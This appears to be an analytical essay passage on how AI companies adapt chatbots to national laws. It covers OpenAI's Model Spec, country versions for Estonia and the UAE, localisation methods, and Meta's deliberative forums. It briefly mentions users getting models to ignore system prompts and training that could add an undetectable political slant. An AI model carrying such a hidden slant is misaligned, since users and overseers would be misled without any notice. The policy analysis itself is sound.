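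The Spec gives the locations of the user and the "developer" (here, a business that builds a product on OpenAI's model) as examples of connecting factors. The Thai student in Berlin should get her satirical poem if she uses ChatGPT itself. If she used a Bangkok company's app built on the same model, one factor would point to Germany and the other to Thailand. The Spec does not rank the two factors, so it does not settle which country's law the model should follow.

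The February policy also differs from the Spec in promising that localisation will not override the Spec's binding rules. The Spec makes an exception for localisation that "relates to legal compliance". Suppose an answer gives three arguments for a government policy and three against, and the law bans the arguments against. Every remaining sentence may be true, but the answer is one-sided, and a notice warning readers about the gap doesn't restore the balance. The Spec also requires the model to avoid undermining users' ability to form informed opinions, which may be impossible under a strict censorship law.

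Some of the promises cover only consumers. OpenAI encourages business customers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to follow the consumer principles, but does not require them to.

| Rule | ChatGPT for consumers | Products and accounts run by businesses, schools or governments |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines on severe harm, manipulation, civic participation and privacy | Apply | Apply |
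| Localisation may not change the balance of facts | Promised, with the Spec's exception for legal compliance | Encouraged, not required |
| Notice when the law causes an omission | Promised in each response | A system-level rule in the Spec, which OpenAI can override |

OpenAI's justification is that anyone can still use the consumer version. This is more convincing for an office worker with a phone than for a pupil whose school has chosen the tool and set the assignment. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so the rules are evidence of what the company intends but may not match what users get.

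### Estonian schools and the Emirati government

Estonia agreed in February 2025 to bring ChatGPT Edu, the edition for schools and universities, to its secondary schools. In the policy published a year later, OpenAI confirmed it was piloting a localised version for Estonian students, with local curricula and teaching methods. The company gave no figures or sample answers, so outsiders cannot judge how much this version differs from ordinary ChatGPT.

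The Emirati version is more controversial. On the day OpenAI published its policy, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, Semafor, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with the AI conglomerate G42 on a version for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser.

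OpenAI officials told Semafor that the UAE version of ChatGPT was for the Emirati government to use. People Semafor did not name said it would suit the country's political outlook and speech restrictions as well as its language. One of them, who had worked on the project, said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That is evidence of what the UAE wanted, but it does not show that OpenAI agreed. The two sides were still working out the details.

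Albergotti also reported that the global ChatGPT would stay available in the UAE. OpenAI planned to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and to tell users when it did. This plan matches the published policy.

A political line matters less in a tool for civil servants, who already write on the government's behalf. It would matter much more if the government put the same tool on a public website, where a resident asking about her visa could also ask about elections.

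Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) describes further agreements that Abu Dhabi and OpenAI signed in November on government services, energy, investment and education. One project converts government rules into a format that AI systems can read. Its first pilot helps officials check food imports and links each assessment to the regulation it is based on, and a person makes the final decision. In a separate five-year agreement, OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 company, plan to expand the use of AI in the country's government, businesses and education.

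Essaid (2026) reports in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* that a senior official dated the partnership to early 2026. The timing fits Semafor's report but does not show that the food-import tool came out of the project Semafor described. Neither side appears to have announced the release of a ChatGPT with an Emirati political outlook. OpenAI may have dropped the idea or supplied such a version to officials without telling the public.

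OpenAI's partnership with the UAE fits awkwardly with how the company presented OpenAI for Countries. In 2025 OpenAI described the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it said included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. *Introducing Stargate UAE* then named the UAE, which Freedom House rates "not free", as the programme's first partner.

### How a company makes a country version

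Training a separate model from scratch for each country would cost far too much. Instead, Albergotti reports, OpenAI adjusts an existing model through post-training, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. This can improve the model's command of a local dialect by making better use of text it has already learned from. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes adding safeguards such as monitoring and enforcement to its products after post-training. A company can therefore adapt the model, its instructions or the checks around it.

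Further training is a good way to adapt language and teaching style, because these affect nearly every sentence the model writes. The company has to collect examples, test the adapted version for safety and run it separately, then repeat much of this work when it replaces the underlying model. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, only about four months after releasing it.

Training can also change more than the company intended. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, the slant from Chinese state media spread to other languages. Similarly, a company that trained a version on Emirati government texts to improve its Arabic could make it more flattering about the monarchy in both Arabic and English. Users would see no notice, because nobody would have removed or added anything identifiable.

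A system prompt is cheaper and quicker to change. In January 2026 OpenAI used one to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A prompt for Estonia could specify a pupil's grade and the terms her exam uses. System prompts work less well for censorship, because a determined user can sometimes get a model to ignore its instructions, and the same request may succeed on one attempt and fail on another.

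Users generally cannot see system messages, so they have to rely on the company's word about what the messages contain. OpenAI promises in *Our approach to the Model Spec* never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. That would rule out a secret instruction to praise a president, but the promise covers only system messages, and a company could achieve the same result through further training.

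A filter is the best method for a narrow legal ban, because the company can attach the required notice to each blocked answer. In the EU, OpenAI uses both automated and human review for content that breaks the law or its own policies. But filters make mistakes, and when forbidden requests are rare, wrongly blocked answers can make up a large share of all blocked answers.

Suppose users in one country send a million messages a day, of which 1,000 ask for material the law forbids. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 950 forbidden requests and 9,990 lawful ones. In more than nine in ten blocked requests, the user would then be told that the law required an omission when it did not. A less sensitive filter would make fewer of these errors but miss more of what the government wants blocked.

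| Method | Best suited to | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Dialect, tone, teaching style | Testing and running another version, then repeating the work for each new model | A slant that nobody intended or can easily detect |
| System prompt | Curriculum, level, simple local rules | Small | Users get round it, or it contains instructions they cannot see |
| Filter | Narrow legal bans | Building it and reviewing its decisions | Blocking lawful questions |

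### A history question in Estonia

Suppose a pupil in Narva, a mostly Russian-speaking city in Estonia, asks whether her country joined the Soviet Union voluntarily in 1940. A localised ChatGPT may answer in Estonian or Russian, at the level of her course and in her exam's terms. It should still tell her, as it should tell a pupil in Lisbon or Nairobi, that Soviet troops had occupied the country and that the election that followed allowed only one approved list of candidates.

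The curriculum raises a harder problem, because every curriculum requires choosing what to teach. A course might have ten lessons on Soviet deportations and one on Estonians who took part in the Holocaust. A model that followed it could answer every question accurately and still bring up the first subject far more often than the second. OpenAI promises to keep the balance of facts, but has not explained whether that means within one answer or over a year of study.

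The promise may not cover this pupil, because she would be using ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI provides through institutions. Her school would only be encouraged to follow the rule on balance. This is probably harmless in Estonia, where teachers, parents and newspapers can criticise a textbook freely. It would be a serious gap in a country whose education ministry wanted a false account of a massacre taught.

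### A question about gay rights

Georgia passed a law in 2024 that restricts the promotion of same-sex relationships, including in schools and broadcasting. Suppose a student in Tbilisi asks the consumer version of ChatGPT which European countries allow same-sex marriage.

The model should answer, because a list of countries promotes nothing and a chatbot is not obviously a school or a broadcaster. If she asks for a speech in favour of same-sex marriage, that is closer to what the law restricts. OpenAI's lawyers would then have to decide how a statute written for other media applies. The Spec does not indicate whether they should choose the narrowest reasonable interpretation or the one safest for the company.

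Albergotti imagines a message telling a student who asks about gay rights that her request violates her country's law. That would be a poor way to apply OpenAI's rules, because she may well have broken no law by asking and the message could frighten her. Under the published rules, ChatGPT should explain which type of material it has left out and why, and then give her the rest of the answer.

The rules also limit which government demands ChatGPT should follow. A root-level rule forbids content that demeans people because of their sexual orientation, so ChatGPT should not call homosexuality a disease even if a law required it. ChatGPT should also give safety-critical information despite a local restriction, which ought to include where to get an HIV test or what to do after a threat of violence.

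The Spec is unclear about what OpenAI should do if a law bans the notice as well as the content. OpenAI would have to break the law, secretly omit the content or refuse the whole request. Refusing seems the least bad choice, since the student would at least know she had not received a full answer.

### Criticism of a ruler

The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law punishes people for publishing material online that ridicules the state or its leaders or damages their reputation. Suppose a woman in Abu Dhabi asks the consumer version of ChatGPT for a satirical article about the president.

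The Spec normally allows political writing for a broad audience but forbids material designed to manipulate a particular person or group, such as posts that play on the economic fears of young British adults to turn them against their government. The satire does not do this, so local law would be the main reason to refuse it. If OpenAI carried out the plan Semafor reported, ChatGPT would probably decline and mention that law.

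This follows less clearly from the Spec. OpenAI ranks its red lines above local law, and one of them concerns "eroding participation in civic processes". A model that refuses to write any criticism of a country's ruler arguably contributes to that erosion. On this reading, ChatGPT should write the article even if Emirati law forbids it. OpenAI may intend the red line to cover only active misuse, such as a campaign to mislead voters, and its willingness to adapt ChatGPT to Emirati law suggests that it does. But OpenAI has not explained exactly what the red line covers.

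Another root-level rule, which bars the model from facilitating "illicit behavior", could lead to a refusal without the promised notice. The rule does not specify whose law makes behaviour illicit. If OpenAI treated the satire as illicit because the UAE bans it, ChatGPT could refuse the request as it would refuse to help with shoplifting. The woman would not learn whether the refusal was due to Emirati law or company policy. To prevent this, OpenAI could state that requests forbidden only by a local speech law always fall under the rule on local law, which requires notice.

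A user in Leeds who makes the same request should get the article, because neither she nor the company that runs ChatGPT is in the UAE. The Oversight Board's results are a reason to check that she gets it.

### What other developers have written

Anthropic's constitution, adopted in January 2026 for its general-access Claude models, leaves much more to the model's judgment. When a request might cause harm, Claude is meant to weigh many values, including the rule of law and legitimate authority but also access to information and political freedom. The constitution has no separate rule for choosing between national laws.

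Anthropic is also more openly sceptical about law as a safeguard. It writes in its constitution that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, or may change in ways that make them more likely, and that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. It cites the persecution of dissidents and journalists as an example of an illegitimate use of power. Claude could therefore give little weight to a law against insulting a ruler, while OpenAI's rules start from compliance and make exceptions.

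Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot tell them why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. OpenAI also promises to tell consumers the reason if it is a legal requirement. OpenAI's promise is more useful to the woman in Abu Dhabi because she would learn that the obstacle was a law, not the quality of her request. Anthropic's approach gives her a better chance of getting the article but less certainty, because the result depends on how Claude weighs the values on that occasion.

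The policy guidelines that Google published for its Gemini app in 2024 are much shorter. They list kinds of output that the app should avoid, including instructions for buying illegal drugs. They do not specify whose law determines whether a drug is illegal, although cannabis is legal to buy in Toronto and carries severe penalties in Singapore. A Gemini user therefore has less information than a ChatGPT user about whose law affected her answer.

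OpenAI has written the clearest rules on local law of the three. It deserves credit for this because clear rules make its choices easier to criticise, but they do not make those choices more legitimate.

### Should a company choose which laws to follow?

The main objection to OpenAI's policy is that a company in San Francisco decides which laws should be obeyed. Its red lines overrule some laws, its lawyers interpret the rest, and the people affected have no vote on either. OpenAI recognises a version of this problem in its explanation of the Spec, where it argues that training models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The red lines also require OpenAI to judge morality, though on a smaller scale.

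Defenders of the policy can reply that the alternatives are worse. OpenAI could withdraw from a country, which would leave users there without ChatGPT, as in China and Russia, where the company does not offer it. Or it could comply with every local law, which would mean helping a government persecute a minority if a law required it. Hardly anyone wants that, and a company that refuses to follow even one law is already choosing which laws to follow.

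This reply shows that the company has to draw a line somewhere, but not that it should do so alone or before anyone has asked. OpenAI could wait for a formal order before applying a speech law, which would leave the government to state exactly what it wants removed and under which provision. Waiting would risk a fine or a sudden block, and could expose users to prosecution in the meantime, so it is not always the kinder choice. But it would keep OpenAI from forbidding more than the law does, as cautious companies tend to do.

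OpenAI could also let outsiders review its decisions, as Meta does with the Oversight Board. Reviewers from several countries could check whether a restriction complies with the red lines and whether a narrower one would be enough. Their authority would still come from OpenAI, but the staff who negotiate contracts with a government would no longer make the final decision on how ChatGPT follows that government's laws.

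The easiest improvement would be a public register listing the laws that OpenAI applies in each country, the content it withholds under each one, and whether a government asked for the restriction. The notices in ChatGPT reach only people who ask about a restricted subject. With a register, an Emirati lawyer could see whether OpenAI was reading a statute more broadly than the courts do, and an exile in London could object on behalf of people who are afraid to.

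A register would be particularly useful in the UAE, where OpenAI wants the government's money and so has a reason to interpret that government's laws broadly. Albergotti notes that MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and that Abu Dhabi could be important to Altman's effort to raise another $50 billion. OpenAI may still apply Emirati law as narrowly as it can, but users cannot tell from a notice in a chat window whether it does.

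## Meta's community forums and other multinational consultations

OpenAI's staff decided how ChatGPT should treat local law. Meta has consulted the public on other questions about chatbots, at events it calls community forums. Since 2023 it has held forums on AI with people from nine countries, most of whom cannot vote in the United States, where the company is based. In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), Meta said it wanted its decisions to be "informed by people and experts from around the world".

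### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll in the late 1980s. Researchers survey a sample, give its members balanced material to read and discuss, and then survey them again. They hope to learn what the wider public would think if it had the same chance to consider the subject, since ordinary polls record opinions on matters that many respondents have never thought about.

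Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs Meta's forums online. A polling firm recruits a sample in each country. Participants receive briefing materials, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against each proposal. They then join video discussions in groups of about ten. Software moderates these discussions by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who have not spoken, intervening when somebody is rude and moving the group to the next proposal. Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of discussions on this platform, the organisers pay participants and assign them to groups at random.

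A control group answers both surveys but does not deliberate. Suppose support for a proposal rises by ten points among participants and by four among the controls. The four points probably reflect something that affected everyone, such as a news story, so the researchers credit the forum with the other six.

### Four countries in 2023

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first forum about AI, held over a weekend in October 2023. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third were interested, and the organisers invited 3,974 of them. Of those invited, 1,545 took part: 336 Brazilians, 402 Germans, 414 Spaniards and 393 Americans. Another 1,108 people served as controls.

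Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and think they generalise to each country's population. This is a little optimistic, because fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed took part, and those willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be unusually interested in them. The control group does not solve this problem, because its members had also volunteered for the forum.

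Participants considered 38 proposals about chatbots' sources, memory, manners and relationships with users. The table shows the percentage in favour of each of seven proposals before and after deliberation.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots meant for information should be predictable, not edgy | 71 → 76 | 63 → 75 | 70 → 75 | 71 → 76 |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if users know and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
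| Chatbots should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Chatbots should draw perspectives from the user's national organisations, unless these conflict with human rights or marginalise groups | 53 → 61 | 58 → 70 | 60 → 68 | 51 → 62 |
| Chatbots should draw perspectives from those organisations whatever their record on human rights | 54 → 44 | 28 → 30 | 35 → 34 | 35 → 39 |
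| Chatbots should draw perspectives from the country that created them | 72 → 77 | 41 → 51 | 39 → 48 | 45 → 58 |
| Chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise answers | 70 → 65 | 33 → 32 | 57 → 59 | 47 → 43 |

The countries agreed most closely on predictability, where their final figures were within about a point of each other. They were almost as close in rejecting the idea that informed users should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romance. About 37% of participants in each country supported that idea.

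Participants from different countries disagreed most about personalisation. After deliberation, twice as many Brazilians as Germans would let a chatbot use people's online activity. Germans were much more accepting if the chatbot asked the user's permission, with 58% in support, but Brazilian support was still 25 points higher.

The two proposals about national organisations are the most useful for deciding whose values a model should follow. They differ mainly in whether human rights set a limit, and that condition raised final support by 18 to 40 points. Participants in all four countries were willing to let a chatbot reflect the user's own country, but only within limits. The participants were not lawyers, yet their view is close to the Oversight Board's position that local law should be respected within the limits of human rights. But "fundamental human rights" is an easy phrase to support,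 and the proposal did not cover disagreements about what those rights require.

### One proposal counted three ways

None of these figures is a joint verdict of the four countries, because the organisers recruited each sample separately and participants met only people from their own country, in their own language. Chang and colleagues therefore ask readers to treat the event as "four independent deliberations".

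In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Fishkin calls the forums "four national experiments". That is more accurate than Broxmeyer's statement, written on Meta's behalf in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, that they bring together people from all over the world "to discuss and debate with each other".

The proposal that chatbots should draw perspectives from the country that created them had final support of 77.4% in Brazil, 51.4% in Germany, 47.9% in Spain and 57.7% in the United States. For most leading models, that country is the United States or China. A company that wanted one answer for all four countries surveyed would have to choose a rule for combining their results.

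The simplest rule is to pool the participants. Multiplying each country's support by its number of participants gives about 260 Brazilians, 207 Germans, 198 Spaniards and 227 Americans in favour. That is 892 of 1,545 participants, or 57.7%, so the proposal passes.

A second rule weights each country by its population. With about 211 million people in Brazil, 84 million in Germany, 48 million in Spain and 335 million in the United States, support is 62.4%. The proposal passes by a wider margin because Brazil, where it was most popular, now has more weight.

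If the company required a majority in every country, the proposal would fail because of Spain. (Chang and colleagues overlook this in their commentary, where they name only two other proposals on perspectives as lacking a majority in every country.)

The choice of rule mattered even more before the deliberations, when only Brazil had a majority in favour.

| Rule | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
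|---|---|---|
| All participants pooled | 48.2%, fails | 57.7%, passes |
| Countries weighted by population | 52.4%, passes | 62.4%, passes |
| Majority in every country | Fails in three countries | Fails in Spain |

Each rule has a drawback. Pooling gives more influence to countries that send more participants. Spain has about a seventh of the United States' population but had more participants, so each Spaniard in effect counted for about seven Americans. Weighting by population would let Brazil and the United States, which have four-fifths of the four countries' combined population, outvote the two European countries on almost everything. Requiring a majority in every country would protect small countries, but it would let Spain block a change that most people in the other three wanted. It would also favour the company's current practice, which stays in place whenever a proposal is blocked.

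The result in Spain was also close. With samples of about 400, the margin of error is around five points, so neither Spain's 47.9% nor Germany's 51.4% is clearly different from half. If about ten more Spaniards had supported the proposal, it would have passed under all three rules.

A majority would not have settled what the company should do, either, because participants rated each proposal separately and could support conflicting ones. Between 62% and 75% of participants in each country also wanted chatbots to cite the user's local media and national organisations, even when these contradicted the values of the chatbot's maker. An American chatbot in Munich cannot always follow both its country of origin and its German sources, but a company could find majority support in Germany for either policy.

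### Five more countries in 2024

The October 2024 forum moved to India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. It had 887 participants. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) also lists 1,033 controls, and the lab again describes the samples as independent. Participants spoke English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, and considered 19 proposals about AI agents, including what the agents should remember and how human they should seem (Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the research centre that houses the lab).

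Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports on what appears to be the Indian part of this forum. The researchers surveyed 1,068 people, placed 570 in the treatment and control groups, and received 271 final surveys.

Participants wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than accept a default or decide only once. They also preferred agents that ask clarifying questions, and wanted to know when an agent was responding to their emotions. These answers resemble those from 2023, which is some evidence that the wish for information and control is not limited to rich countries.

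The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* also reports that participants preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardised ones. This supports the kind of localisation OpenAI offers. But the announcement gives no percentages, and people who prefer a culturally familiar assistant may not want one that follows their government's speech laws.

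The countries differed more in their general attitude to AI. In later figures from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), the share of Nigerian participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose from 77% to 89% over the event. In Turkey it rose from 76% to 88%, in Saudi Arabia from 76% to 84% and in India from 71% to 83%. In South Africa it rose only from 63% to 64%.

This forum reached people whom American and European legislators do not represent. But Saudis and Turks can be imprisoned for satirizing their rulers. If Meta used the same method to ask them about such satire, some might well give the safe answer, especially on a video call with strangers.

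### The industry-wide forum of 2025

In November 2025 five other companies, Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal, joined Meta for a forum on AI agents. It had 503 participants from India and the United States. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, written by the organisers, reports that participants accepted agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if a person had to approve the agent's final action.

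Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in both countries wanted agents that fit their culture, but preferred to tell the agent their preferences themselves rather than have it infer a culture from their location or language. This result bears directly on how a company should adapt a model to different countries.

OpenAI's rules on local law refer to the user's location, and the models that Wang and Suresh tested often relied on the language of the prompt. A setting that lets users choose their own cultural context would suit a Mandarin speaker in Toronto much better than either.

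Such a setting would work for manners, holidays and examples, but not for binding law. The Thai government would not accept that a company had complied with section 112 if a user in Bangkok could escape it by selecting British norms. A company would need to separate the two, letting users choose cultural norms and telling them which legal restrictions apply. The forum's published findings concern cultural norms.

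### Who should make rules for AI glasses

Meta held another forum in the same month, on AI glasses and other wearable devices, with 261 participants in India and 319 in the United States. The lab published the results in June 2026. This forum asked participants directly who should make the rules, although glasses that record bystanders raise different problems from a chatbot's opinions.

Participants rated each possible decision-maker separately, so they could support several. The table shows the percentage who supported each one, before and after deliberation, for decisions about the use of glasses in public places.

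| Who should decide | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 65 → 74 | 32 → 39 |
| People themselves, guided by social norms | 73 → 71 | 59 → 68 |
| Companies | 58 → 53 | 23 → 24 |
| The AI assistant on the glasses | 62 → 50 | 22 → 20 |
| Nobody: there should be no rules | 42 → 37 | 36 → 24 |

Indian participants slightly preferred government rules to individual choice. Americans strongly preferred individual choice, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that many distrusted the government's motives and competence. After deliberation, support for government rules rose by about nine points in India and seven in the United States, so the countries moved no closer together and ended 35 points apart.

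Participants in the two countries agreed much more about workplaces and schools, where about 80% in each wanted the institution to decide. Large majorities in both also wanted to control when their own glasses recorded.

Indian and American participants differed over how large a role government should have, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes that consultation can replace national law. Many Indian participants might say that Meta should have asked their government. If Meta follows the majority in each country, it will give government a larger role in India than in the United States, and it will end up with separate national rules again.

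These results also deserve some caution. The lab describes the Indian participants as a representative sample of the general population, but 63% lived in cities, 62% were men and 45% were graduates. Nearly two-thirds of Indians live in the countryside, and far fewer than 45% have a degree. A forum that represents India's online, educated public is still useful to a company whose customers are mostly online, but rural Indians with less education might have answered differently.

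### Who sets the agenda

Chang and colleagues state that Meta selected the four countries for the 2023 forum, all of which had many Meta users. This is a sensible way to study customers, but a weaker basis for rules that will also affect people in small countries or in countries where Meta has few users. Neither Thailand nor Kenya has been part of any of these forums on AI.

Meta also has the main say over the subject. The company says in its overview of the programme that it looks for topics that are important, involve hard trade-offs and affect more than one product. It then develops the educational material with the Stanford lab and other experts. For the industry-wide forum, the organisers gathered views on questions "the AI industry is considering", according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future*.

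Outsiders check the material. For the industry-wide forum, they included the Center for Democracy and Technology, academics from two Indian institutions, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that also runs its own international consultations (Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*). Participants also write their own questions for the experts. These safeguards make the discussion of a proposal fairer, but they don't add proposals that are missing from the agenda.

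The most important omission is political criticism. The 2023 report groups its proposals under twelve questions, and none concerns whether a chatbot should help people criticise a government. The closest question is about offensive subjects. Between 66% and 73% of participants in each country wanted chatbots to be inoffensive by default. Each country was split roughly in half or leaned against letting chatbots discuss subjects that some people find offensive, provided users know about it, with support between 42% and 51%.

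A company could cite the first result to justify refusing to write a satirical poem about the king of Thailand. But a participant who dislikes crude jokes about religion may think it essential that people can mock a ruler. Meta would have learned much more by asking people in Bangkok and Berlin the same question about the poem itself.

### What Meta changed

Meta's fullest account of the 2023 results is *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, last updated in March 2026. Meta says the forum guided features that tell users about AI, such as notifications, and informed its strategy on what chatbots may remember. It also says the results helped a design team choose a more neutral experience as the default for AI agents.

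These claims are plausible, since participants did ask for information and control. But Meta does not name or date a feature, or say what the team would have done otherwise. Privacy law in Europe and Brazil already gave the company a reason to tell users what it does with their data.

Meta's accounts of later forums are less detailed. *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* calls the findings a helpful perspective but lists no product changes. For the glasses, *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* says product teams "receive briefings" on the results. The clearest example of an effect comes from a 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality, which Meta says played a direct role in adding "mute assist", an automatic speech detection tool, to its virtual worlds.

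Meta also appears not to have applied one of the forum's clearest results. In 2023 more than 70% of participants in every country wanted chatbots to keep to friendly companionship and avoid romance. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passage. The forum was advisory, so Meta broke no promise to the participants, but their views evidently either had not reached the people who wrote the guidelines or had not persuaded them.

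### OpenAI's survey and Anthropic's American sample

In 2023, OpenAI funded experiments with public input under the name Democratic Inputs to AI. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a critical comment on the programme, notes that OpenAI did not treat the results as binding, though it left open the possibility of a binding process later.

In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a survey more closely tied to a finished rulebook, its Model Spec. About 1,000 people from various countries read a set of contested requests with several possible answers to each, ranked the answers and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and researchers looked for places where the two rankings differed.

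The participants mostly agreed with the Spec. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the text and adopted some of them. It rejected a proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale. It postponed a proposal to allow erotica for adults, which it said matched its intentions but needed more research and product work.

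OpenAI's survey included no group discussion, so participants could not hear one another's objections. About 1,000 people also cannot represent the world, and OpenAI had written the rules used for comparison. But the company had to respond to particular proposals, and readers can compare its responses with the published Spec. Meta has no equivalent public document where readers could look for the effects of a forum.

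Anthropic's experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, gave participants more control over the agenda. In 2023, according to Tech Policy Press, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered about 1,000 people to draft principles for a model. Participants voted on one another's statements and added more than a thousand of their own. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. That model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less bias in tests covering nine social characteristics.

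In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, and credited the public exercise as the source. One principle is a modest result, but it is more specific than anything Meta has reported from its forums on AI.

However, every participant was American. The sample roughly matched American adults in age, gender, income and region, so Anthropic could learn a good deal from it about what Americans wanted. For a Kenyan user, those thousand people are arguably a worse source of rules than Congress, since Kenya's government can at least negotiate with the US government.

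The experiment did not set a lasting practice either. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) argues that the constitution Anthropic adopted in January 2026, however thoughtfully drafted, still rests on corporate judgment. He calls it a "placeholder for the governance structures we have not yet built".

### Forums and legislatures

The main advantage of a forum over a legislature is that its members can come from different countries. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues for putting questions about AI to a small sample of everyone affected, drawn from a region or even the whole world. A parliament could hear foreign witnesses, but it would still answer to its own voters. Sampling also includes people who would never run for office and have no money for a campaign.

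A forum can also address details that no statute covers. German law does not determine whether a chatbot should remember last week's conversation or flirt with a lonely user. Participants in the 2023 forum had clear views on both, and did not seem to think the law was enough. Among Brazilians, 64% agreed that users should be free to interact with chatbots in any way "within legal bounds", regardless of whether they were informed, but fewer than half of participants in each of the other countries did. This fits Kolt and colleagues' view that the law is only a minimum.

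Forums are also quick. The 2023 event took a weekend and the lab published its analysis six months later, whereas the EU took more than three years to turn the Commission's first draft of the AI Act into law.

A community forum cannot compel anyone to act, and it lacks the public procedures that give law its claim to legitimacy. A participant in Lagos cannot sue Meta for ignoring her, and because nobody elected her, other Nigerians have no reason to feel bound by what she decided. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of how AI companies collect feedback, concludes that corporate deliberations may change how a company decides but "do not significantly alter the power dynamics" between users, the public and platforms.

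A sponsor can also stop or change its consultations if it dislikes the results. Meta can choose another subject or country for next year's forum, or hold none, whereas a parliament must let the winners of an election take their seats even if it dislikes the result.

The organisers have several replies. Fishkin argues that people's "considered judgments" after hearing the arguments are valuable to a company even if they don't bind it. Broxmeyer describes the forums as a complement to advice from experts and others, so Meta does not present them as a vote. The company also says it asked about broad principles in 2023 so that it could return to the answers as the technology changed. This would explain why few features can be traced to the event, but it also makes the claim of influence very hard to check.

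The phrase "considered judgments" needs qualification. Participants learned a good deal. For example, the share of German participants who could say what a chatbot's "hallucination" is rose from 40% to 60%. But after the event, only 21% of participants in Spain and 24% in the United States correctly answered a question about the kind of data that large language models train on. Many of the people who judged which perspectives a chatbot should draw on therefore did not know where it gets them. This is a reason to read the percentages as considered opinions rather than expert advice, but not a reason to prefer a parliament, since voters and legislators are often no better informed.

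After the 2024 forum, the organisers responded to criticism with some reforms. Meta promised to publish more about how it uses the results. The lab arranged calls with past participants to explain what had happened since, and Meta agreed to support independent researchers who would study the data. These are improvements, particularly the support for researchers, although it ties them to the company they are assessing.

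In a stronger reform, the sponsoring company would commit itself before the event. It could let outsiders choose the countries and some of the questions, publish the rule for combining results, and promise to respond to each proposal with reasons by a fixed date. The company would still make the final decision, but it could no longer choose the countries, the questions or the counting method after it had an idea of the results.

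Deliberation can also inform legislation. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado to discuss proposals from Colorado's AI law, according to its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. A legislature, rather than a company, had written the proposals. Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) goes further and proposes that the public help draft the constitutions that companies use in training.

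Ireland has shown how a deliberative body's advice can lead to binding law. In 2017, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee then considered the question, and voters repealed the ban the following year. The assembly had influence because an elected parliament had asked for its advice and voters could make the result law. A forum drawn from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States has no common parliament to report to, so for now its recommendations go to Meta.
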